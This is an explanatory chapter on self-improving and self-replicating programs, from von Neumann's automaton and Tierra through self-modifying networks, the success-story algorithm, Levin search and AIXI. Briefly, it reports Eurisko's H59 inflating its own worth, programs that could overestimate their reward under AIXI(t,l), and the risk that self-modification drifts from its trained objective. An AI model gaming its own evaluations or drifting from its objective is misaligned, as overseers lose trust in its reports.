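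Researchers have applied the same principle to language models, which often write out long chains of reasoning even for easy questions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains models with a reward based on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The reward rises when a chain of reasoning makes the correct answer more likely and falls as the chain gets longer. Three models trained this way generated 20 to 37 percent less text than with standard methods and did about as well on their tasks. Here too the regress stops at a human choice, because the researchers decided how much each extra piece of reasoning lowers the reward.

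## Self-copying automata and evolving programs

Evolution improves organisms without anyone reasoning about how they work, and several researchers tried to improve programs the same way. The programs copy themselves, some copies contain random changes, and the versions that copy themselves most successfully become the most common. In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to take part in such a process.

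### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann started from the puzzle of how living things have had descendants far more complicated than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another machine apparently needs a full description of it, plus rules for assembling it, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

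In John von Neumann's design, a machine floats among a large supply of simple parts, such as girders, muscles and switches. It has three units and a description, a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building something.

- The constructor, A, follows a description and builds whatever it describes, using up the description in the process.
- The copier, B, turns one description into two.
- The controller, C, runs B and then A. It attaches the remaining description to the new machine and cuts both loose.

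If the description covers A, B and C themselves, the new machine is a complete copy with its own description. The parent no longer has one, and Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that the copier should therefore make three copies of the description if the parent is to reproduce again.

A description that had to include itself would need to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the machine avoids this because its constructor interprets the description as instructions, while its copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Cells do much the same with DNA, whose structure biologists discovered four years after the lectures.

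Changes to the description are inherited for the same reason. Suppose the machine also has a unit D that plays no part in reproduction. If a random change damages D itself, the offspring still get a normal D, because the constructor builds them from the description. If the change is in the description of D, the offspring and all their descendants have both the altered description and an altered D. A change to the description of A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile.

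Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so. He described this process as potentially "explosive" 16 years before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said it depended on what counted as a part.

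The design shows that a machine can copy itself and pass on changes, but it gives no reason to expect the changes to add up to better machines. A machine without D can build one with D only if the description it carries already includes D. Anything really new has to come from a mutation. Von Neumann left the question of evolution partly open because he had no precise definition of an efficient machine.

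Von Neumann later worked on a version in which the machine is a pattern on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, but never finished it. Pesavento describes a working implementation in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote a self-copying program himself and let it evolve. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explains that he did not use ordinary machine code because almost any random change to it produces a program that doesn't work, much as Friedberg had found. He also worried that programs evolving on a real machine could become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

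He therefore designed a virtual computer, Tierra, with a language of only 32 instructions. The instructions contain no numbers, because every possible number would in effect create another instruction. Jumps use patterns instead of numerical addresses. A jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest 1110, so it still works if the code in between changes length.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes Tierra, a system in which programs took turns using the processor and shared a memory of about 60,000 instructions. When the memory was 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs. It generally deleted the oldest first, but errors moved a program closer to deletion. Bits occasionally flipped at random, and flipped more often during copying. Ray set no goal beyond copying and survival, so programs that copied themselves quickly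 and avoided deletion became common.

His first program, the ancestor, had 80 instructions. It found its own beginning and end, reserved a block of memory of the right size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Its descendants included the following:

| Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|
| 45 | A parasite that runs another program's copying routine |
| 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
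| 51 | A parasite that gets past this resistance |
| 80 | Copies itself, and makes parasites copy it too |
| 61 | Copies itself only when next to similar programs |
| 27 | Exploits groups of the 61-instruction programs |
| 22 | The shortest program that copies itself unaided |

A single flipped bit can produce the 45-instruction parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the first marker changes to 1110, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those instructions. The offspring has no copying routine, but it can search for a neighbor's and use that, because Tierra lets programs run each other's code but not overwrite it. If hosts become scarce, most parasites fail to find one and die, and the hosts recover.

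The 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, while the ancestor needed 839 the first time. In another run, a 36-instruction program copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Programmers use the same technique and call it unrolling the loop.

Tierra's 22-instruction replicator is far smaller than the millions of parts von Neumann guessed would be needed. But one Tierra instruction can search memory for a pattern or split off a finished offspring, and von Neumann's machine would need many parts to do either.

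### Evolving a complex function in Avida

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations that the researchers choose. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a function with many interdependent parts could evolve.

The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was nand, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. EQU requires at least five nands, along with instructions that move the data. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

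Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not perform any of the operations. Only 15 of its instructions were needed for copying, and the rest were blanks. Performing an operation multiplied a program's processor time by anywhere from 2 for the easiest to 32 for EQU.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
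| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million for the populations given all nine rewards. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which the other populations built EQU.

In Yudkowsky's example of the eye, the parts are useless separately. Avida shows one way around this problem, which is that the parts can be useful for something else first. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Simpler operations already depended on 22 of those 35.

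The mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet reversing it afterward eliminated EQU. Hill-climbing would have rejected that mutation, but in Avida a less fit program could still reproduce for a while.

However, the researchers had set up the sequence of rewards. This resembles Minsky's advice to give a learner problems in order of difficulty, and someone has to know roughly which easier problems lead toward the hard one.

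### Genetic programming and its metalevel

A program evolved for a particular task does not have to copy itself. Genetic programming applies a genetic algorithm, like the one in EvoSort, to whole programs, and an outside routine scores and copies them. Nichael Cramer evolved simple multiplication programs this way in 1985, and John Koza developed the method in Lisp from the late 1980s.

Suppose the task is to find the formula *x*² + *x* from examples of its values. One program in the population computes *x* · *x* + 3, and another computes *x* − 5. Crossover swaps a piece of one program with a piece of the other. Swapping the 3 with the *x* in the second program gives *x* · *x* + *x*, which is correct, and 3 − 5, which is useless. Both new programs run because each swapped piece is a complete expression. Most swaps make a program worse, but crossover can move a working piece of code in one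 step, whereas Friedberg's machine had to assemble it one instruction at a time.

In ordinary genetic programming, the rules for altering programs never change. In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving them as well. These rules, or operators, are themselves programs, so they can form a second population. An operator does well if the programs it produces do well. For example, an operator that swaps only small pieces of programs might beat one that swaps pieces of any size. A third population can alter the operators, a fourth can alter the third, and so on.

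Schmidhuber (2017) calls the first two of these additional levels Meta-GP and Meta-Meta-GP, and describes the thesis as the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI. According to the thesis abstract, which appears in a bibliography by Langdon, a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning. The design meets Han and colleagues' standard for recursive self-improvement because an improved operator produces later programs.

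Each extra level adds a great deal of computing time. If it takes one second to score a program and 1,000 programs to judge an operator, judging an operator takes about 17 minutes. If it then takes 1,000 operators to judge a program that alters operators, judging that program takes nearly 12 days. At the same ratio, one more level would take about 32 years per trial. The higher levels would therefore get very few trials unless each trial needed much less evidence.

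### Replicators from random code

People wrote the first replicators in Tierra and Avida. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza found self-copying Lisp programs by random search and then evolved them. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether replicators would appear if random programs simply ran on one another.

The experiments mostly used BFF, a language with ten instructions. Each of 131,072 programs began as 64 random bytes, most of which were not instructions and had no effect when run. In every round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and split it again. The system did not score programs and had no built-in way of copying a program.

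In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. One of these programs copied its code backward, which worked because the code was a palindrome.

Self-replicating programs took over about as often when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues turned off random mutation. Replicators present at the start could not explain the takeovers either. When the researchers planted a replicator at the start, 22 percent of runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with only three of 1,000 runs without a planted one. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

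The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since revised the explanation. The team, which includes Agüera y Arcas, developed a test that detects a replicator directly, before it has spread. It runs a program against random partners for five generations and checks how much of the program survives. The researchers then counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before finding a replicator:

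| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs running on each other in BFF | 5 million |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because a program's partner starts 64 bytes after it. Letting programs modify each other worked better than drawing bytes uniformly, but drawing bytes from a better mixture was much faster. With the best mixture, even changing one byte in 200 at a time found a replicator after 1.9 million programs. Minsky had used a similar comparison with chance to criticize Friedberg's machine.

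People chose the better mixtures, but it takes little insight to use instructions for half the bytes. A replicator still cannot spread without interaction. The 2024 experiments could detect only takeovers, so they could not separate how replicators appear from how they spread.

### Copying is the goal

| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Every instruction in the programs | Random errors and faulty copying | Success at copying and avoiding deletion | The virtual computer and the reaper |
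| Avida | Every instruction in the programs | Copying errors | Success at copying, with extra time for chosen operations | The virtual computer and the rewards |
| Genetic programming | The programs | Crossover and mutation | Score on the task | The operators and the scoring |
| Meta-genetic programming | The programs and the operators | Operators at the level above | Score on the task, directly or through offspring | The scoring and any top level |
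| BFF | Every byte in the programs | Programs running on each other, and mutation | Success at copying over other programs | The language and the pairing |

Selection can keep a useful change that nobody understands and no program has proved correct. It can also discard something useful to people if copying is faster without it. Ray suggested inserting application code into Tierra's programs and rewarding them with processor time according to how well the code worked. Without the reward, the extra code would only slow copying, and any program that lost it would have an advantage.

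In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) observed a conflict between self-copying and computing. They started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and gave them polynomials to compute. A program that computed its polynomial correctly became more likely to interact with another program, but it had to do any copying itself. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do the arithmetic, and the number of polynomials solved fell.

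Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Copying then took only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of polynomials solved rose. This change also happened without a reward, but more slowly. The programs solved more of the hard polynomials when Cicala and colleagues built copying into the system instead of making programs evolve it.

### Why progress levels off

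When Tierra favored short programs, each run reached a minimum length and stayed there. One run reached 22 instructions, but others stopped at 27 or 30, apparently because no small change led to anything shorter. When Tierra favored long programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions, but their length doesn't show that they could do more.

Ray hoped that programs would keep one another evolving, because each new parasite or defense changes what the others must do to succeed. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, an Avida study, supports part of this idea. If coevolution also makes a population better at evolving, the effect is close to recursive self-improvement, although no program has to understand or plan it.

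How a population is divided also matters. Cicala and colleagues tested programs on 32 polynomials of increasing difficulty. When each polynomial had its own population of 524,288 programs, no run solved more than 15. They then divided a single population of that size into 32 groups, one per polynomial, and let 5 percent of pairings draw a partner from the whole population. This worked far better, because programs that solved easy polynomials spread to groups working on harder ones. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

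Even so, the programs could improve only so far. Cicala and colleagues attribute this to the 32-byte limit on program length and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a task. Longer programs would allow more improvement, but there are vastly more of them to search, and most random changes would still be useless or harmful.

All these replicators can pass on random changes to their descendants, as von Neumann required, but none has set off the explosive growth he thought possible. Growth also requires a steady supply of changes that selection favors, and random mutation seems to produce too few. Two systems from 2025, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, use a language model to propose the changes instead.

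## Neural networks and policies that modify themselves

Schmidhuber's 1987 design for evolving the rules of evolution needed another population of programs for every level of improvement. In the 1990s he looked for learners that would combine all the levels, with one set of numbers determining both how the learner acts and how it changes those numbers. One was a neural network, and another was a table of probabilities.

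### A network with access to its own weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. In a recurrent network, the units' activity feeds back into the network at the next step, so earlier inputs can affect later outputs. Programmers usually train the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network does not influence how this procedure works.

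In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described a recurrent network that can read and change its own weights. Every connection has an address in binary digits. A network with 1,000 connections needs ten digits, which give 1,024 addresses. Besides its ordinary inputs and outputs, the network has

- ten outputs that select a connection to read, and an input that receives its weight at the next step
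- ten outputs that select a connection to change, and one more, Δ, that sets the size of the change
- inputs that carry the errors in its ordinary outputs.

At each step, every weight changes by the rule

new weight = old weight + Δ × *g*

where *g* is close to 1 if the connection's address matches the selected one and close to 0 if it doesn't. If the selected connection has a weight of 0.5 and Δ is 0.3, the weight becomes 0.8. The connections that lead to Δ have addresses too. By strengthening one of them, the network can make its later changes larger, which amounts to raising its own learning rate.

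A network with random weights would change itself at random, so Schmidhuber used ordinary gradient descent to find good starting weights. The network works through a training sequence, which can contain several tasks, and rewrites its weights as it goes. Gradient descent then calculates how each starting weight affected the total error, including through all the later self-modifications, and adjusts the starting weights. The next sequence begins from these adjusted weights, without the changes the network made during the last one.

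Gradient descent and the error measure belong to the fixed core because they operate outside the network, which has no addresses for them. They also provide the only acceptance rule. During a sequence, every change takes effect immediately, whether or not it helps, and only the total error shows whether the starting weights led to useful changes. The network must not be able to modify the error measure, for the same reason that the sorting program must not be able to modify its timer.

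The method's computation per step grows in proportion to *n*² log *n* for a network with *n* connections. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 connections needs about ten million operations per step, while running an ordinary network of this size takes about a thousand. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, which are sets of starting weights that no small adjustment can improve, even though much better sets exist. He called the design a thought experiment, and in a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (1993), he left experiments for the future.

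### Learning with fixed weights

In 2001 Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used gradient descent to produce a learning rule in a network that does not change its own weights. At each step, the network receives a new example and the correct answer to the previous one. The task differs from one sequence to the next, so the network can't do well by memorizing answers. Over many sequences, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network uses the feedback well. The programmers then freeze the weights, but the network can still learn a new task because its activity carries information from one step to the next.

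Nobody wrote the resulting learning rule, but it is as fixed as the rules Samuel wrote for his checkers program. The network does not modify itself, because its parameters stay the same. In practice, a network that changed its own parameters would differ partly by having more memory. A network with 128 units can store what it learns in 128 activity levels, but it can have over 16,000 connections between those units.

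### The modern self-referential matrix

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, finally tested a self-modifying network. They started from a design in which a "slow" network continually rewrites the weights of a "fast" one, while the slow network's own weights stay fixed after training. A third network could rewrite the slow one, but then the third would be fixed, so the team merged all the levels into a single weight matrix, *W*, that modifies itself.

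At each step *W* turns the input into an output, a learning rate and two patterns, the key and the query. The system then feeds both patterns back through *W* and changes *W* so that its response to the key moves toward its response to the query:

new *W* = *W* + rate × (response to query − response to key) ⊗ key

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number on its left by every number on its right, which gives a matrix of changes. In the simplest case, if the response to the key is 2, the response to the query is 6 and the rate is 0.5, the same key then produces 4. Because *W* also produces the keys, queries and rates, each change affects how *W* makes the next one. As in 1993, gradient descent trains only the starting weights.

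Irie and colleagues trained several networks on six video games at once and tested them on new levels. The networks shared a design for processing images and differed in the part that came after it:

| Network | What changes during play | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without memory | Nothing that lasts beyond a step | 16.4 |
| Recurrent network | Activity | 15.7 |
| The matrix with self-modification removed | Nothing that lasts beyond a step | 15.3 |
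| DeltaNet, a slow network that rewrites a fast one | The fast weights | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | All the weights in the matrix | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly helped, since the score fell to 16.1 when the team reset the matrix to its starting weights every 50 steps. But DeltaNet, whose slow weights never change, came within 1.4 points of the self-referential matrix, and each network's score varied by more than that between tests. The games therefore provide little evidence that a network gains from also changing the weights that determine how it modifies itself.

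A test with a sudden change of task gives somewhat better evidence. The networks first learned to classify handwritten characters from a few examples, and then the images switched to photographs. The matrix classified 53.3 percent of the photographs correctly and DeltaNet 50.4 percent, though the two had done about equally well on the characters. This fits the idea that changing how a network adapts is most useful when the task changes. Irie and colleagues did not measure whether the matrix became better at improving itself, and left that for later work. They also warned that its changes might not preserve the objective they had trained it for.

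*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix to learn a series of tasks, and again gradient descent trains only the starting weights. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (2025), one network writes all the weights of another to achieve a requested amount of reward, but does not rewrite its own.

### The success-story algorithm

Gradient descent can train these networks because training can run many sequences and start each one from chosen weights. A robot that learns throughout a single lifetime can't start again. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) designed an acceptance rule for this situation in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*.

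The learner has a policy, which determines how likely it is to take each action, and some of the actions edit the policy. Before each edit, the system saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. The stack also holds checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to then. At each evaluation, the success-story algorithm does the following:

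1. It calculates the reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint, and since the one before that (or since the start, if there is no other).
2. If the rate since the newest checkpoint is higher, it keeps the remaining edits and adds a checkpoint for the present.
3. Otherwise it undoes every edit made since the newest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint, and returns to step 1.

Suppose the learner has earned a total reward of 200 by time 1000, and the stack has checkpoints at times 400 and 700.

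| Measured from | Reward by then | Reward since | Time since | Rate since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 200 | 1000 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 50 | 150 | 600 | 0.25 |
| 700 | 140 | 60 | 300 | 0.20 |

The rate since 700 is lower than the rate since 400, so the algorithm undoes the edits made from 700 on. The rate since 400 is higher than the rate since the start, so the edits made between 400 and 700 stay. The algorithm then adds a checkpoint at 1000.

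Although the periods overlap, comparing them shows whether reward arrived faster after a checkpoint than in the stretch just before it. In this example, the learner earned a reward of 0.3 per unit of time between times 400 and 700, and 0.2 afterward.

Undoing an edit does not erase the time it wasted. The 300 steps after step 700 still count in the reward rate since step 400, which would otherwise be 0.3, so bad edits can make earlier good ones look worse. But the same calculation also credits an early edit with the reward from all later edits, including those it made possible. An edit that only improves how the policy learns can therefore survive. Time spent learning counts too, so a slow learning method must lead to enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes.

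### Seven goals in a maze

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tested the algorithm on an agent that had to find up to seven goals in a 23-by-23 labyrinth. The agent could tell only whether there was a wall ahead and whether the squares to its left and right were free, so many places looked the same. Its programs combined eight movement instructions with a jump instruction that repeated part of the program. One movement instruction, for example, made the agent go forward until the square on its left was free and then turn left. If the agent hit a wall, the program ended and the agent went back to the start.

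The policy was a table of probabilities for the instruction at each position in a program. A search procedure tried out programs and gave more time to the more probable ones. Whenever a program reached a goal, a learning step raised the probabilities of its instructions. The agent looked for the four easiest goals in each of ten rounds, then for five goals in ten more rounds, and so on up to seven. The table gives the thousands of steps needed to find all the goals in the first round with each set:

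| Method | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with fixed probabilities | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Search with learning | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Search with learning and the success-story algorithm | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Most of the gain on seven goals came from learning, which made the search 96 times faster. The success-story algorithm cut the remaining work by a fifth. Over all 40 rounds, it cut the total by more than half, from 1.82 million steps to 873,000. These figures use each method's best learning rate. Every learning rate worked with the success-story algorithm, but many failed on many of the goals without it.

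The algorithm helped most after the agent had found the fifth goal. By then the probabilities fitted the shortest route to that goal too closely, and finding the sixth required a different jump. As time passed without enough new reward, the algorithm undid some of the edits, which made the right jump more likely. At the end of the experiment, 63 edits remained, compared with 996 when nothing could undo them.

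The researchers also ran the success-story version with the probabilities reset whenever the set of goals grew. With resets, the first round with seven goals took 405,000 steps instead of 230,000, but the last took 2,673 instead of 4,728. Earlier edits helped the agent find a route sooner but made it harder to find the shortest one.

### A policy that edits itself

In the maze, the learning step was a fixed routine. Schmidhuber and colleagues also built a version, called incremental self-improvement, in which the policy edits itself. Its policy has 50 cells, each with a probability for every number from 0 to 6. The system draws a number from each cell in turn and reads the numbers as instructions and their arguments. One instruction raises a chosen probability by 15 percent. Another ends a series of edits and sets how many rewards the system must receive before the next evaluation. These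 instructions have probabilities too, so an edit can make later edits more frequent or direct them at other cells.

The team gave this system a series of functions to compute, from *x* + *y* up to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. After about 100 million trials, it could compute the last one almost perfectly. Its program subtracted twice to get *x* + *y* − *z* and then squared the result three times. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The system made around 500,000 edits, of which about 200 survived. Soon after the start, it began to use the editing instruction much more often, then used it less near the end, when there was little left to learn.

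Random search is a weak baseline because it started on the hardest function, without first training on the easier ones. In Avida, rewarding simpler operations was enough to turn failure into success. Giving the same series of functions to a learner with a fixed learning rule would have shown how much the self-editing contributed. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much the system had used its edits to improve its editing.

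| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix | Every weight in the matrix | The network's own outputs | None during a sequence, lower total error in training | Gradient descent, the error measure and the wiring |
| Incremental self-improvement | Every probability in the policy | Editing instructions drawn from the policy | A higher reward rate since each surviving checkpoint | The success-story algorithm, the instruction set and the rewards |

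### What the guarantee covers

After every evaluation, the reward rate since each surviving checkpoint is higher than the rate since the one before it. This is true in any environment because the algorithm undoes edits that violate it, going back to the first checkpoint if necessary. But the guarantee concerns only the past, and it doesn't show that an edit caused the improvement that followed. The algorithm keeps or undoes all edits between two checkpoints together, so a useless edit can survive because a good one was made in the same interval. It can also survive because the learner was lucky afterward, though a statistical test could reduce the influence of luck. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) later described a program that must prove a change is useful before making it.

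A changing environment can mislead the algorithm even when luck plays no part. Suppose that in the example above, the task becomes harder at time 1000. With the edits made between 400 and 700, the learner now earns 0.1 per unit of time, twice the 0.05 it would earn without them. But its average since 400 keeps falling, and at time 4000 it reaches 0.125, the rate the learner earned before the edits. If the learner has found nothing better by then, the algorithm undoes the edits and halves the learner's income. If the task had become easier instead, the algorithm would have kept useless edits.

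A small informal replication, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, had this problem in a 5-by-5 maze with a goal that moved three times. Under the strict rule, each move led the algorithm to undo edits until the stack was empty, so the programmers gave every edit 200 steps before its first test. The agent then reached the goal in 83 percent of its later attempts at each task, compared with 70 percent without the success-story algorithm. It succeeded every time if it started from scratch whenever the goal moved. But relearning such a small maze is easy, and the replication used a different learning method, so it is weak evidence about harder problems. Bossens (2020) found, in a thesis on learners that face many tasks, *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, that correcting for the tasks' different reward functions helped to avoid forgetting.

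Another weakness of incremental self-improvement is that it runs an evaluation only after a certain number of rewards, so an edit that stops the rewards also delays the test that would undo it. Schmidhuber and colleagues kept every probability in the policy at 0.001 or more, so the policy never completely stops trying other actions and will probably earn a reward eventually.

*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) described the method as "waiting to be re-discovered". *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (Bossens, Townsend and Sobey, 2019) compared it with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network that uses a fixed learning rule to predict how much reward each action will bring. The comparison used ten difficult mazes in which the agent could see only the four neighboring squares. After 80 million steps from a fixed starting position,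 the self-editing policy earned reward at about 2.5 percent of the best possible rate, and the Q-network at about 40 percent. The two also differed in computing time, as most runs of the self-editing learners took 20 to 60 hours and those of the Q-network took 40 to 50 days.

The number of surviving edits also jumped just before the end of each run. Bossens and colleagues explained that the algorithm had evaluated the latest edits only a few times and had not yet removed the useless ones.

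The self-editing policy did much better when it could use a neural network. With a small network that it could use and modify, it reached about 10 percent of the best possible rate. When Bossens and colleagues let it choose when to use and train a Q-network, it performed as well as the Q-network alone. It learned to rely on the network near the goal and to avoid using it in dead ends, where the Q-network alone often got stuck.

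## Problem solvers that search all possible programs

The agent in Schmidhuber's maze found its programs with a variant of universal search, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973. Universal search works on any problem whose answers are easy to check, even if nobody knows how to solve it.

### Levin's universal search

Levin's method runs every possible program, giving each a share of the computer's time. The same approach works for someone who has two programs for a job and doesn't know which is faster. If each gets half the time, the job takes at most twice as long as it would with the faster program alone.

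Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. Universal search gives a program of *l* bits about 2⁻ˡ of the total time. Most programs print nonsense or run forever. Whenever a program prints a pair of numbers, the search multiplies them and stops if the product is 8,051, as it is for 83 and 97.

A computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so it works in rounds. In a round with a time limit of *T* steps, a program that is *l* bits long gets 2⁻ˡ × *T* steps, so only finitely many programs get at least one step. If no answer passes the check, the computer doubles *T* and starts again. The programs must be encoded so that none is the beginning of another, because otherwise their shares could add up to more than *T* steps.

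If some program of *l* bits produces and checks an answer in *t* steps, universal search needs at most about 2ˡ × *t* steps, apart from a small factor for the restarts. For a solver that needs 1,000 steps, this gives:

| Length of the solver | Steps for universal search | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About a billion | 1 second |
| 40 bits | About a million billion | 13 days |
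| 60 bits | About a billion trillion | 37,000 years |

Sixty bits are less than eight characters of ordinary text.

The factor 2ˡ is the same for every input. If a 60-bit program is the fastest way to factor numbers, universal search is about 10¹⁸ times slower than that program, whether the number has ten digits or a million. This makes universal search asymptotically optimal, meaning it is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, even if nobody has written that program.

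Levin stated this result without proof in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Levin Translation* (2024) that Russian papers of the time were famous for omitting proofs. Levin's two-page paper also contains his independent discovery of NP-completeness, which roughly means that a fast method for any one of certain search problems would give a fast method for all of them.

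Levin knew that the constant could be too large for practical use. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, quotes him as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite".

### HSEARCH

Some problems have answers that are hard to check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that checking the product of two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers took, as far as he knew, about as long as computing it. The ordinary method of computing it takes about 2*n*³ steps, and Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 whose time grows only as *n*^2.81. Universal search would have to check an enormous number of wrong products.

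Marcus Hutter's alternative, known as HSEARCH, looks for a proof that a program is always right, so it doesn't have to check the program's answers. The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, or a slow program that solves it. HSEARCH then runs three routines side by side:

1. With a tenth of the time, it goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program meets the specification and stays within some time bound, it adds the program and the bound to a list.
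2. With another tenth, it calculates what these bounds are for the present input, and keeps track of the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It stops after 1 step, then starts again for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, switching each time to whichever program now has the lowest bound. The first program to finish supplies the answer.

Because of the restarts, HSEARCH never spends too long on a slow program after finding a faster one. Hutter proved that, for any program with a suitable proof, the total time on an input *x* is at most

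5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*

where *t*(*x*) is the program's proven time bound. The constants *c* and *d* depend on the program and the proof but not on *x*. A bound such as 2*n*³ takes very little time to calculate, so on large enough inputs HSEARCH is about five times slower than the proven bound of the best program. If there is an undiscovered way to multiply tables in a time proportional to *n*² log *n*, and a proof of this exists, then HSEARCH already achieves that rate of growth. According to Schmidhuber, Hutter later found that the factor of 5 could be brought as close to 1 as desired.

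The additive constant *c* makes HSEARCH impractical. To reach a proof of *L* bits, HSEARCH must first go through the shorter ones, and their number doubles with every extra bit. By Hutter's formula, a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes *c* larger than 10³⁰⁰ steps. HSEARCH can save its list of programs for later inputs, so it needs to run this search only once, but no computer could ever finish it.

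The guarantee also covers only programs with proofs. Hutter needed this restriction because, by Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program. HSEARCH itself has no such proof, as the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter, so it can never put itself on its list of acceptable programs. A proof in the formal system that HSEARCH is always right would also prove that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem rules out such a proof.

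### AIXI and AIXI(*t*,*l*)

A robot can't use universal search to choose its behavior, because testing one behavior could take its whole life. Hutter (2000) defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which acts and receives rewards, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It gives a program of *l* bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future date.

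No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output. Hutter therefore described AIXI(*t*,*l*), which chooses among programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXI(*t*,*l*) takes the action with the highest estimate.

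AIXI(*t*,*l*) follows the program with the highest estimate of its own reward, so a program could win by overestimating, much as Eurisko's H59 inflated its own worth. To prevent this, AIXI(*t*,*l*) first searches all proofs up to *L* bits long and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter puts the set-up time on the order of *L*² × 2ᴸ and the time for each action on the order of *t* × 2ˡ. Even if *l* is 100, there could be 10³⁰ programs to run before every action. Set-up takes far longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXI(*t*,*l*) may also pass over a program that acts well if a high estimate for it can't be justified.

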